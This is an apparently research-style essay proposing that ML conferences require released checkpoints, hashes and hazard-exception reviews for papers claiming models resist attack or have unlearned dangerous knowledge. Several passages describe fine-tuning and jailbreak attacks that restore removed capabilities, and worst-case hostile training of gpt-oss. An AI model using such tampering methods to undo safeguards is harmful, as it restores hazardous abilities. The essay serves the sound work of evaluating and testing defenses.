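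A mathematical proof that a method resists attack needs no checkpoint. But many papers with such proofs also report how accurate a trained classifier remains under the guarantee, and the rule should cover that classifier because the reported accuracy depends on it. Exempting every paper in the "Theory" category at NeurIPS would therefore be too broad, especially since authors choose the category themselves.

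The checkpoint requirement would apply to an interpretability paper if its abstract claimed that switching off an internal feature makes a model immune to jailbreaks, but not if the paper only mentioned robustness as a possible application.

Some defenses add instructions or filters around a model without changing it. If the model is public, the authors need only give its exact version and release their code.

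A checkpoint requirement is harder to apply to defenses of closed products. If a company claims only that its chatbot resists hostile prompts, it could provide an unchanging query interface instead of the weights. That would not be enough if the company also claims that the defense survives further training. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) suggests a possible substitute. Under that proposal, companies would publish a smaller analog of each leading model within one to three months of deploying it, with weights, training scripts or equivalent documentation, and a permissive license. A company could apply its defense to the small model and let outsiders attack it. The results would be evidence about the method, but outsiders would still not have tested the product itself, and the company should say so in the paper.

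The rule should also apply to outsiders who rebuild a defense and report that it fails, so that the original authors can examine the rebuilt model.

Authors might respond to a checkpoint rule by defending only small models that are easy to release. This would change little for academic groups, because most of the language model defenses that outsiders have re-tested already use models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The loss would be greater if companies stopped publishing results on large models. At a minimum, authors should state the size of the tested model in the abstract, so that readers don't mistake a result on 8 billion weights for one on 800 billion.

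### What authors would release

The defended checkpoint is the central item, but outsiders need a few others to interpret an attack on it.

| Item | Possible requirement | What the imaginary team would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Defended checkpoint | The exact weights behind each headline result | 16 gigabytes, or about 84 megabytes if it trained a small adapter |
| Undefended base | A link to the exact version, or the weights if they are not public | A link to Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
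| Attack logs | Every attack tried, with its settings, budget and score | A text file that includes the failed attacks |
| Training seeds | The seed and score of every completed run | One line per run |

Authors write their own logs, so a team that trained 20 versions and reported only the one that got the luckiest score could leave out the other 19. Keita and Homan (2026) argue that computer science conferences should require tamper-evident records that authors cannot later alter or deny and that tie a paper's numbers to a computation that was actually run. This would make an invented score much harder to publish. But a record of the reported run would not by itself reveal the runs the team left out, and a genuine record of a test against a weak attack would still provide very little evidence that a defense works.

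A long list of requirements could burden small groups the most. Releasing an existing model takes few resources. At 100 megabits per second, the imaginary team could upload its full checkpoint in about 21 minutes. Requiring three seeds, however, would triple the training. That may be acceptable for a method that uses a few thousand passages, but not for one that trains a language model from scratch, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The rule should therefore require authors to disclose the runs they did, but not to do more.

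Small groups that cannot afford to retrain a defended model would also benefit from the checkpoints that others release. The rule would shift some work from the many groups that might test a defense to the group that proposed it.

Another objection is that outsiders will tune their attacks to one checkpoint and find a flaw peculiar to it. This is a fair test of a claim about that model, because anyone who wants to misuse a published model can also tune an attack to it. But if the claim is about the method in general, the flaw might not appear in another training run. Outsiders could check by developing the attack on one checkpoint and trying it on a second, either released by the authors or retrained from their code.

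The objection is stronger when a company's product shares weights with the research model. An attacker could then use the released copy to develop prompts that work on the product, so the company would have a reason to ask for gated access.

### When authors would hand over the model

If authors had to submit the checkpoint with the paper, reviewers could attack the checkpoint before deciding. But NeurIPS accepts about one in four papers. If defense papers are accepted at the same rate, the conference would collect about four checkpoints for each one it published, and few reviewers would open them.

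Waiting until the final version to require the checkpoint avoids most of this work, but a team could then train a stronger model after reading its reviews and release that one instead. A hash, a short string of characters computed from a file, would prevent the switch because changing even one weight produces a different string. The team would print the hash in its submission, and after acceptance a program would check that the uploaded file matched it. Russinovich already publishes hashes with the lists that describe his data and attack settings.

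A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since submission. Someone would still have to run the model to confirm the reported scores. For the hypothetical team, that means running the model on 1,273 multiple-choice questions, which is a short job on one GPU.

Printing a hash of the weights at submission and uploading them after acceptance seems the best compromise for a conference as large as NeurIPS. Most of the failures described earlier came to light after publication, when researchers with time and a particular interest attacked the models. The drawback is that an expert reviewer who wanted to test a suspicious claim would have to ask for the model. NeurIPS would need to let authors send a link to weights on request, as it already does for code.

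### Where the model would be kept

Authors who share a checkpoint during review must hide their identities. For its 2027 conference, USENIX requires authors to finalize the anonymous web addresses in the paper by the deadline, then gives them three days to remove identifying details and upload the files. After that, they may not change anything. ICML similarly requires authors who use an anonymous GitHub repository to link to a branch they will not modify after the deadline.

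Anonymous repositories can expire, so authors need to deposit a second copy of their artifact, under their own names, in an archive that will keep it. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) reports an audit of 104 papers on using language models and agents to validate software vulnerabilities. Outsiders could reach the main artifact for 59 of them (57%). Two anonymous repositories worked when the researchers first checked but had expired by the time they tried to download the contents. Both were on a service that USENIX recommends for source code during review, with an expiry date set for the conference cycle.

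There is fairly good evidence that conferences can influence where researchers host their artifacts. In *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 9,000 papers published since 2000 at the four leading security conferences and found that recent policy changes coincided with clear shifts toward stable hosting.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that when a model is too risky to share by anonymous link, a secure host should learn the authors' identities but give the panel a package without names. The paper's ordinary reviewers would not know who wrote it either. The host could then verify where the model came from, though an expert on the panel might still recognize a company's model from its behavior.

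The rule should specify a file format too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) warns that people may reuse research artifacts in real systems and carry hidden security risks into them. Some older checkpoint formats can run arbitrary code when loaded, so authors should use a format that stores only the weights and basic information about them.

### Penalties and lost papers

A conference could reject a paper submitted without the required material, withdraw its acceptance later, or publish it with a visible label. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a different penalty for each fault: authors who justified their tier badly would have to revise, those who refused to move to a more open tier would get a "Restricted Claim" label, and those who asked for confidential review in bad faith would have their paper rejected.

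Withdrawing acceptance, as USENIX does, is a suitable penalty for a missing checkpoint, because the paper has already been accepted and the authors only need to upload a file. Disagreements over whether a sentence is a defense claim call for a milder response, such as asking the authors to reword it.

A conference should not penalize authors when someone later breaks their defense, because a penalty would give them a strong reason to avoid the rule or to release a model too damaged to be useful. The re-evaluation could instead be published separately and linked to the original. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues for a dedicated place to publish such work.

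It is hard to say how many authors would comply. The number of artifacts in the *USENIX Security* tally nearly tripled when sharing became mandatory, but Vansteenhuyse and colleagues found that sharing did not consistently increase with recent policy changes at the four conferences. Both findings could be right, because the tally counts only artifacts that went through the conference's evaluation. Many authors may have already been posting their code on GitHub before the rule and then had to submit it for checking. In that case, the rule did more to preserve artifacts than to persuade secretive authors to share.

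Sharing can also become normal over a longer period. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that the proportion of International Conference on Software Engineering papers linking to an artifact rose from 56% in 2015 to 91% in 2024. These figures don't show how much conference policy contributed to the increase.

None of these sources counts the papers that authors sent elsewhere, so there is little evidence about whether companies would abandon a conference with a checkpoint rule. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that a company's refusal to allow even confidential review is informative. The first argument is weaker because AI companies publish influential safety results in their own reports, and *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code partly to keep company research in peer-reviewed journals.

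If a conference lost such papers, its reviewers would not get to examine the methods. But a company that published an untested defense on its own website would do so without the conference's endorsement, which could be better for readers who treat acceptance as a sign that a defense works.

### Who would test the models

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) observes that reviewers cannot empirically verify defenses because of the enormous number of submissions. It also describes the opposite problem, in which reviewers reject a defense because some adaptive attack might break it, without having an attack in mind. In one case, a reviewer told authors to run adaptive attacks they had already run. The authors asked how to design a better one and got no answer. If a checkpoint were available, an area chair could at least ask a skeptical reviewer to try an attack or describe one that someone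 else could run.

The rule doesn't need to make reviewers attack anything, which would have been unrealistic six years ago. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested image defenses and concluded that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated". Coding agents have since made that conclusion outdated, as the *Claudini* experiments showed.

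Testing a released checkpoint might cost a conference roughly $1,000. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations of each of nine attacks. If each run of a fine-tuning attack on an 8-billion-parameter model takes an hour on a GPU rented at $3 an hour, one attack would cost $120 and all nine would cost $1,080. The median cost of fully reproducing one of the ICML 2026 papers selected for talks was about $8,900. The comparison is loose because those papers cover many subjects, but a released checkpoint does spare testers the cost of training the model again.

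NeurIPS or ICML could run a standard set of attacks on every accepted defense and publish the attack success rates. To run the attacks during review, they would have to change their confidentiality rules or use a sanctioned agent. A low success rate would still be weak evidence of security, because authors would soon learn the standard attacks and train against them, so outsiders would also need to be free to try other attacks.

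Agents would save less time on models that only a panel may see. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each submission would take 40 to 60 hours of panel time. If one in a thousand NeurIPS submissions (about 22 papers) needed such a review, the panel would spend 880 to 1,320 hours on them.

### A draft rule

With these choices, the requirement could fit in a paragraph:

> If the title, abstract or conclusion claims that a trained model resists attack or has lost a capability, the authors must state which attacks and what budget the claim covers. They must identify the undefended base model, list every attack and training run, and print a hash of the tested weights in the submission. Before the final version is due, they must deposit those weights in a permanent archive. The conference will withdraw its acceptance if the weights are missing or do not match the hash, unless it has approved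 an exception.

The wording leaves two large gaps. The conference would need grounds for granting exceptions, particularly for hazardous models, and someone to decide whether a stated budget is too small for the claim to be meaningful.

### Labeling the claim instead

A milder rule would let any authors withhold the checkpoint without giving a reason, as long as the abstract said that outsiders could not test the defended model. The conference would repeat that statement on the paper's web page. This rule would need no exception committee or secure storage, and companies could keep publishing.

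Russinovich already provides most of the necessary information in *Fool's Gold*, his paper on models that give fluent but wrong answers after an attacker removes their refusals. He releases the training and attack code and numerical results, but withholds the attacked and defended checkpoints and some attack specifications. Vetted researchers can request the full scoring instructions. He acknowledges in an appendix that outsiders would need restricted material to reproduce the exact training runs. The milder rule would move the main point of this statement to the abstract, where more readers would see it.

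A newly released checkpoint and a withheld one are both untested by outsiders, so the label needs to show whether outside testing is possible. "Weights available, no outside test reported" and "Weights withheld, outside testing not possible" would make the difference clear. "Publicly Reproducible", one of the labels that Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest, could give the impression that someone has already reproduced the result.

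Labels also lose their effect if every paper has one. ICML offers a standard sentence that authors may copy for their impact statement, and a standard sentence about withheld weights could become just as easy to ignore. Later papers might cite the low attack score and leave out the label. The conference could counter this by publishing yearly counts of labeled papers and by telling reviewers to mark down a paper that withholds its model when its main contribution is a secure model, though that instruction would make the label start to work like a requirement.

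The label would be a sensible first step for a conference that has no custodian and no experience with exceptions. It would also show how many defense papers withhold their models, which nobody currently knows. But it would not give outsiders anything new to test.

### The 8-billion-parameter example under both rules

Suppose the imaginary team submits its unlearning paper to NeurIPS under each version, using the 2026 dates.

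| Stage | Required checkpoint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Before submission | The team saves the tested weights, logs its runs and computes a hash | The team decides whether to release the weights |
| 6 May, submission | The paper includes the hash, a link to Llama and the attacks covered by the claim | The abstract includes a sentence that the weights are not available |
| Review | Reviewers check the claim against the logs and may ask for the model | Reviewers take the sentence into account |
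| 24 September, decision | NeurIPS accepts the paper on condition that the team deposits the weights | NeurIPS accepts the paper |
| Final version | A program checks the hash, and a volunteer reruns the biology test | An editor checks that the sentence is still there |
| After publication | Outsiders attack the original model | Outsiders attack a rebuilt model |

Requiring a checkpoint could change the paper before anyone outside the team sees it. The team has a good reason to fine-tune the model itself if it knows that others soon will. In the experiment by Che and colleagues that supplies the team's numbers, the best tampering attack raised biology accuracy from 0.26 to 0.66. After a result like that, the team could no longer write that the hazardous knowledge was gone. It could still report that the best of five prompt attacks raised accuracy to only 0.28. That claim is narrower, but it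 might interest a company that keeps its weights private.

If the team skips the test and keeps the original wording, the volunteer will confirm the score of 0.26 and the paper will be published. An outsider can then download the model, fine-tune it and report 0.66. Because the downloaded model's hash matches the one in the submission, the team cannot blame the higher score on a faulty rebuild.

Under the label, the same outsider has to retrain the model with the team's code, using substitutes for the restricted passages. If the rebuilt model also reaches 0.66, the team can still object to the substitute passages or the settings. The team might then weaken its claim, but NeurIPS allows only minor changes for a short time after the conference, so the original abstract would probably remain in the proceedings.

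## How a hazard exception could be judged

Under the draft rule, a paper loses its acceptance if its authors don't deposit the tested weights, unless the conference has approved an exception. If exceptions are too easy to get, few authors will deposit weights, because almost any model that deals with biology or hacking can be made to sound dangerous. The judge therefore needs a way to determine whether the model itself is dangerous, however alarming its topic.

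### What the checkpoint adds

The most useful test is marginal hazard, meaning what someone could do with the checkpoint that they cannot already do with public models and information. The idea comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which defines the marginal risk of models with public weights as the extra risk to society compared with closed models, existing technology such as web search, or another stated baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus in favor of judging openness this way.

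For a single checkpoint M, let C be the best score on a dangerous task that an attacker with a given budget can reach from a given set of models. Then:

marginal hazard of M = C(public models and M) − C(public models)

A test score is only a rough measure of harm, but the formula shows why the base model matters. In the experiment that supplied the imaginary team's numbers, the best tampering attack restored biology accuracy to 0.66, slightly below the original Llama's 0.70. An attacker would therefore end up with a slightly less capable model than someone who downloaded the original. The marginal hazard is close to zero, so the team has only a weak reason to withhold its model.

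The same is true whenever the base model is public and the method only removes knowledge. Authors have a better case for an exception if they started from a closed model more capable than any public one, or if they trained a comparison model on hazardous data. A checkpoint can also be hazardous because it saves work. Someone who can run a model but not train one might gain a lot from it, even if an expert could have built it from public parts.

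### Criticism of marginal risk

Most criticism of marginal risk is about companies that use it to justify a release. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. They consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure, but warn that comparing against competitors could let small increases build up unnoticed. If each new public model scored two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous capabilities, no single release would look serious, but after 15 releases the score would have risen by 30 points.

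Whether anyone notices risk building up across releases depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Developers often don't specify which they mean, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also criticizes their inconsistent baselines. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), comparing each open-weight release with the previous one is "a slippery slope", because nobody can withdraw the earlier models. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can stay under any limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps.

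These objections have little force against the imaginary team, because removing knowledge from a public model doesn't raise the ceiling. They matter more when authors have trained a new model. A conference could respond by comparing checkpoints with the public models available on a fixed date and setting an absolute level of capability above which no comparison would justify a release. It should also consider combinations of models, since Williams and colleagues note that two models with different strengths might do more harm together than either could alone. This is why the formula adds M to the public models instead of testing it separately.

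Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not enough to make a release decision, because it doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of openness or cover unforeseen dangers. For a defense paper, the main benefit of openness is that outsiders can find out whether the defense works. Anyone judging an exception therefore has to consider how much testing it would prevent as well as how much harm it might avert.

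### Claiming both removal and danger

Authors who say that their method removed a dangerous capability may also say that the resulting checkpoint is too dangerous to release. The two statements seem to conflict:

1. The method removed the capability, and no attacker within the stated budget can recover it.
2. If so, the checkpoint gives such an attacker no more help than a model that never had the capability.
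3. A model that never had the capability is not dangerous on that account.
4. The authors want to withhold the checkpoint because an attacker could use the capability.

If the first three statements are true, the authors have no reason to fear attackers within the budget. Either the defense is weaker than the paper claims or the model is safer than the exception request suggests.

Authors can believe that their defense probably removed a dangerous capability and still fear a small chance of serious harm. Let p be the probability that someone recovers the capability, and D the harm they could then do beyond what public models already allow. The expected added harm is p × D. A team that is 95% sure of its defense has a p of 0.05, and if D is a serious contribution to a biological attack, a 5% chance is reason enough for caution.

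This reply is sound, but only when D is large. The imaginary team's D is close to zero regardless of p, because an attacker who recovers the knowledge has only rebuilt something like the public Llama model. A company that applied the same method to a closed frontier model could make the argument honestly.

The authors might also fear attackers who exceed the budget. A paper can consistently claim that a model resists 500 steps of fine-tuning and warn that 50,000 steps might break it. Or the authors might worry about another ability of the model, such as hacking, that the defense never addressed. Each of these reasons is legitimate, but the authors should state which one they mean, because the judge would look for different evidence in each case.

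Even when information has been removed from a model, it may be easy to put back. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives mathematical examples in which a model holds no information about some data and yet acquires it in a single step of fine-tuning. These are constructed cases, and real models may behave differently. But because such cases are possible, authors who have evidence only that information is gone should not claim that it is hard to put back.

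Authors who ask for an exception because the removal might fail should word the paper accordingly. If they tell the judge there is a one-in-five chance that an attacker within the budget could restore the knowledge, their abstract cannot say that nobody can. The imaginary team's "the hazardous knowledge is gone" would have to become something like this:

> Biology accuracy fell to 0.26, and our own attacks of up to 500 fine-tuning steps did not raise it above 0.30. We cannot rule out recovery by stronger attacks, so we have withheld the weights.

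The conference could print the authors' estimate of p beside the abstract. Nobody can measure p precisely, and some teams will pick whatever number suits them. But a team that gives a tiny p to make its defense look strong weakens its case for an exception, and a team that gives a large p has to tone down its abstract.

### What authors should submit

Kapoor and colleagues break a risk assessment into six steps: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe existing defenses, show what risk the open model adds, consider how easily society could defend against that added risk, and state the uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Authors requesting an exception shortly before a deadline would probably do no better without a form.

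OpenAI produced a good example of the evidence in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made the model as dangerous as they could. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained one version on biology problems with a web browser, and another on hacking contests with a computer terminal. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

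The researchers compared the results with three public models and with OpenAI's closed o3 model. The hazardous biology version beat o3 by one point on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about three to five points higher than the public DeepSeek R1 model with browsing. The hacking version barely improved and stayed below o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI released it.

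The comparison probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers gave it the full hostile training but tested the other public models largely as released. A conference should avoid this flaw, since an author seeking an exception could exploit it by attacking their own checkpoint much harder than the public alternatives. The baseline can also go out of date quickly. SecureBio's tests did not include two of the three public models, which came out after it had finished.

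A request for an exception could therefore consist of:

- the dangerous task, the kind of attacker and the attacker's budget
- scores for the defended checkpoint, the undefended base and the strongest public models, before and after the same attacks
- the authors' estimate of the chance that an attacker recovers the capability, with reasons
- a list of everything else the authors plan to publish
- a hash of the weights and a proposed substitute for public release

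The list of other releases matters because withholding one file may achieve nothing. Carter and Butchello point out that a skilled user with a model's code, training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. A team that publishes its recipe and data but withholds the weights protects the public only if training is expensive, and training small add-on components on a few thousand passages is not.

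Few university groups could match OpenAI's effort, and the conference shouldn't expect them to. For a model of 8 billion weights, a few dozen fine-tuning runs on the checkpoint and on one good public model would be enough to show whether the two differ meaningfully.

### Who would decide

| Judge | Expertise | Conflicts | Confidentiality | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper reviewers | Know defenses, seldom weapons | May be rivals in a small field | Files go to several anonymous people | Fits the review schedule | Authors' reply, then the chairs |
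| Ethics reviewers | Know research harms in general | Less likely to be rivals | Same weakness | Fits the review schedule | Little to appeal, since they only advise |
| Artifact committee | Can run and compare models | Similar to paper reviewers | Confidentiality rules, but volunteers' machines | Weeks | To the chairs |
| Outside body | Can hire specialists in the hazard | May depend on companies for funds | Can use vetted staff and secure computers | Slow without advance agreements | Needs its own procedure |

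USENIX left the decision to the paper's reviewers for its 2026 meeting, and USENIX Security's artifact instructions describe no appeal. Reviewers are well placed to judge whether a missing file prevents them from checking the main claim, but much less able to judge whether a model would help someone grow a virus.

Expert reviewers may also have a stake in the outcome. USENIX excludes reviewers who share an institution with an author, belong to an organization that funds the author's research, ever supervised or studied under an author, or have worked with one in the current year or the previous two. But its chairs can overrule a declared conflict if the reviewer is only a potential competitor. That is sensible for ordinary reviewing, since competitors often know the subject best, but it is more awkward when judging a hazard exception, because a competitor might want to break the model or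 see the paper fail.

Ethics reviewers can advise but not decide, and their training is usually broad, but they could still usefully check whether authors worked backwards from the decision they wanted. USENIX warns against this in its ethics guidelines and asks authors to imagine how someone outside the project would judge the research. It also doesn't accept approval from a university ethics board as sufficient, because such boards often don't understand computer security. A conference should be equally cautious about a letter from a university biosafety office, which may know about viruses but not about fine-tuning.

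An artifact committee could settle the easiest requests. Its members know how to load a model and run a test, and they can look up whether the base model is public. USENIX Security already asks authors to flag artifacts that perform destructive operations so that evaluators can take precautions. It also lets authors provide access to their own hardware instead of handing over files, which would keep a hazardous model's weights off volunteer evaluators' machines.

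The hard requests should go to an outside body with experts in both the hazard and the attacks. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the hostile training, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), while SecureBio, an outside organization, ran tests. An internal group can improve a company's own decision, but a conference could not rely on it to judge that company's request. A government institute would be more independent of companies, though it too can have conflicts. Several *Deep Ignorance* researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, so the institute would have had to step aside if their paper had needed an exception.

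A two-stage review seems best. The artifact committee would reject requests that clearly fail, such as those for a model made only by removing knowledge from a public base model, and send the rest to the outside body. Suppose NeurIPS received 22 requests and 15 were easy to reject. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a confidential panel would need 40 to 60 hours per case, so the outside body would spend 280 to 420 hours on the remaining seven, about a third of what all 22 would take.

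NeurIPS has 141 days between submission and decision, which should be enough time to judge exception requests if authors file them with the paper and the committee answers the easy ones within two weeks. Authors whose requests are refused should get written reasons and one appeal to people who took no part in the first decision. If the outside body is late, the conference could accept the paper provisionally while a custodian holds the weights. Authors should also be able to withdraw the paper instead of releasing a model they believe is dangerous.

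### What authors could provide instead

Authors who are excused from public release should still allow some testing. They could provide gated access, let reviewers inspect the artifact, release a surrogate checkpoint or have a named third party attack the defense, but each option leaves something untested.

Gated access comes closest to public release, because approved researchers can fine-tune the real model and choose their own attacks. But it misses attacks that rejected applicants would have found, and some of the best attacks on language models have come from large, open competitions. Gated weights can also leak. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, which was meant for approved researchers in early 2023 but soon became available to almost anyone. Gated access is therefore a poor choice for the most dangerous models. For those, a host should run the attacks and give testers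 only the scores.

Reviewers can inspect the real model quickly, while the conference can still reject the paper. But a reviewer may have only a few days and one GPU, so inspection mainly catches careless mistakes. It cannot test the model against attacks invented after publication, and readers have to trust the reviewer's result.

A surrogate checkpoint is a model with the same defense applied to harmless material, so anyone can be allowed to attack it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical documents from the training data and, at regular intervals during training, pushed the model away from predicting some of the removed text. For the largest model, with about a billion weights, an attacker needed roughly 2.1 million tokens of medical text to undo the defense, compared with 0.1 million when the researchers had only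 filtered the data. They released the code, and because the subject is harmless, nobody would need an exception to release the models.

The same experiment shows why results from a small surrogate can be misleading. With 113 million weights, recovery took only about three times as much training under the defense as it did under filtering, but with a billion weights it took about 20 times as much. Someone who tested only the small model would have badly underestimated the defense on the larger one, and another defense might get weaker with size instead.

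The availability of attack data can also differ. Medical papers are plentiful, but O'Brien and colleagues think good data for teaching a model about real biological threats may be hard to get. They note that even the relatively harmless WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create. A surrogate can therefore show whether a method works in general, but not that the hazardous model is secure.

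A named third party can attack the real model with time and equipment that a reviewer lacks, and readers can judge its record. They still depend on the testers' skill and choice of attacks, and a clean result may only mean that the testers missed something. To be worth much, the agreement should let the testers pick the attacks, keep a copy of the model available for later rounds, and publish the success rates even if the authors dislike them. SecureBio's work on gpt-oss was narrower because it measured what the hostile training had already produced.

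Authors who get an exception should normally provide two substitutes, one that tests the actual weights, such as a third-party attack, and one that is open to everyone, such as a surrogate model. If the surrogate breaks easily, readers have reason to doubt the hidden model. If the third party attacks both models and gets different results, the surrogate was probably a bad match.

### Five cases decided

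| Case | Exception from public release? | What outsiders would get |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning on a public 8-billion-parameter model | No | The checkpoint |
| The same method on a closed frontier model | Yes, if the model exceeds public ones on the dangerous task | A third-party attack and a public surrogate |
| A deliberately hazardous comparison model | Yes | Scores and a hash, with the weights in sealed storage |
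| A model trained on filtered data, with its unfiltered twin | No, unless the twin exceeds public models | Both checkpoints, but not the removed text |
| A robust image classifier | No, unless it protects a system in use | The checkpoint |

The imaginary team is the first case, and similar studies have been published. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied a new unlearning method to the public Llama-3.1-8B model. They trained it to unlearn a body of hazardous text, fine-tuned it on 80% of that text, and tested it on the other 20%. They split the text to minimize overlap between the two parts, so a rising score would suggest that old knowledge had returned. On cybersecurity questions, the original model scored 57.6%. Their best version scored 25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after the fine-tuning attack, while the score with a standard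 method rebounded to 54.6%.

That result is promising, and outsiders should test it. But Xiao and colleagues say in their discussion of broader impacts that they release no checkpoints, hazardous datasets or other high-risk assets. Withholding hazardous data may be reasonable. There is less reason to withhold the unlearned checkpoint, because an attacker who completely reversed the unlearning would have roughly the cybersecurity knowledge of a model that Meta already gives away. Under the draft rule, Xiao and colleagues would have to release the checkpoint, and Russinovich would probably have to release the defended models in *Fool's Gold*, which he also built on public models.

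Such a team's best remaining argument is that someone might be able to extract restricted passages used in training from the weights. This is possible in principle, so the committee should let the team try. If the passages come from published papers, as the imaginary team's do, even a successful extraction would reveal little.

A closed frontier model is different because a failed defense could give people abilities that no public model offers. Publishing the weights would also release all the model's other abilities, including ones the paper never discusses. The company should get an exception only after showing that its model beats the best public ones on a dangerous task. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss shows that a model can be private until the day of publication and still add little to what public models can do. Commercial interest seems to explain most of the withholding of AlphaFold 3.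 If a company's main concern is likewise that competitors would copy its model, it should say so, and the conference should label the paper untestable instead of granting a hazard exception.

The exception would not cover the wording of the claim. If the third party tried only prompts and 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the abstract should claim resistance only to those attacks and should not say that the knowledge is gone.

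OpenAI has decided the third case in practice. It released gpt-oss but kept the hostile versions private, and Wallace and colleagues described the training only in general terms. This was the right decision, because the hostile versions took expert data and a great deal of computing to make, and publishing them would have saved an attacker real work. Withholding them also does fairly little harm to science, since outsiders can download gpt-oss and try their own hostile training. A paper's defense claim is about the defended model, and the comparison model is used only to measure it.

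An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on published biology papers is a weaker candidate, since many people could make one in an afternoon. I would still allow the exception, because readers need its scores far more than its weights. The authors should deposit a sealed copy so that an investigator could check the scores if someone accused them of making the undefended model look worse or better than it was.

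O'Brien and colleagues faced the fourth case with *Deep Ignorance*. They needed no exception because they released both the models trained on filtered data and the unfiltered twin, which outsiders need to see how much the filtering achieved. They justified the release partly by arguing that their models were weaker than existing public ones. They had stopped training once the twin reached about 50% on the WMDP biology test, whereas the public Llama-3-8B scored 70% in the experiment behind the imaginary team's numbers.

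They did withhold the text they had filtered out, "in an abundance of caution". This probably gives only limited protection, because the source text and filtering code are public and the original filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or roughly $8,600 at $3 per GPU-hour. But releasing the filtered-out text would spare an attacker that work, and few outsiders need it to test attacks on the models, so a committee should accept the decision to withhold it. If a later team trained an unfiltered twin that surpassed every public model on dangerous biology, it could restrict access to the twin. The filtered model would need its own comparison with public models, because a generally more capable model might make better use of dangerous information that an attacker supplies.

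An image classifier usually has no dangerous knowledge to recover. The worst an attacker can do with the weights is find pictures that fool it, which is also what testers try to do, and RobustBench has collected such checkpoints for years. A classifier already in use, for example to screen uploads for illegal images, would be an exception, because attackers could practice on the public copy and use the results against the live system. The company running it could keep that checkpoint gated until it has replaced the system, as security researchers delay publishing an attack until a fix is ready, and release a version trained on ordinary pictures in the meantime.

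### Excusing too much and releasing too much

Wrongly granting an exception is easier to correct than wrongly refusing one. If a conference excuses a harmless checkpoint, the defense goes untested, but the conference can later withdraw the exception and publish the file, provided that a custodian has the weights. The hash will show that it is the same model. Forcing the release of a dangerous checkpoint may help someone cause serious harm, and a public release cannot be reversed.

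This difference is a good reason to keep the weights sealed while a serious request is undecided. A few months' delay rarely matters much to a research result, and most re-evaluations of published defenses came out long after the original papers.

But an unjustified exception can also do permanent damage. A developer who trusts an untested method and publishes a powerful model's weights cannot recall them either. An outsider with the original checkpoint might have found the method's flaw in an afternoon. Secrecy about a weak defense can therefore lead to the kind of release the exception was meant to prevent.

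The difference in reversibility is also irrelevant when a release adds no hazard. The imaginary team couldn't recall its checkpoint after publication, but the more knowledgeable Llama model it came from can't be recalled either. A committee that cited irreversibility in every case would excuse nearly every team, regardless of how much it had to hide.

Exceptions should expire unless the authors renew them. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that public models are only six to twelve months behind closed ones, so a checkpoint that exceeds every public model at submission may be unremarkable a year later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cautions that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm could follow, and recommends triggers for re-evaluating a model. A yearly review would suit a conference, or sooner if someone breaks the surrogate or publishes a model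 of similar ability.

The committee would face the boiling-frog problem again at the review. If public models have caught up with a hazardous checkpoint, the marginal test favors releasing it, even though the rise in public models' capabilities may be alarming. An absolute limit would keep the most dangerous checkpoints sealed even then. Keeping them sealed might provide little protection by that point, but approved testers could still attack the model, so the conference would lose little by waiting.
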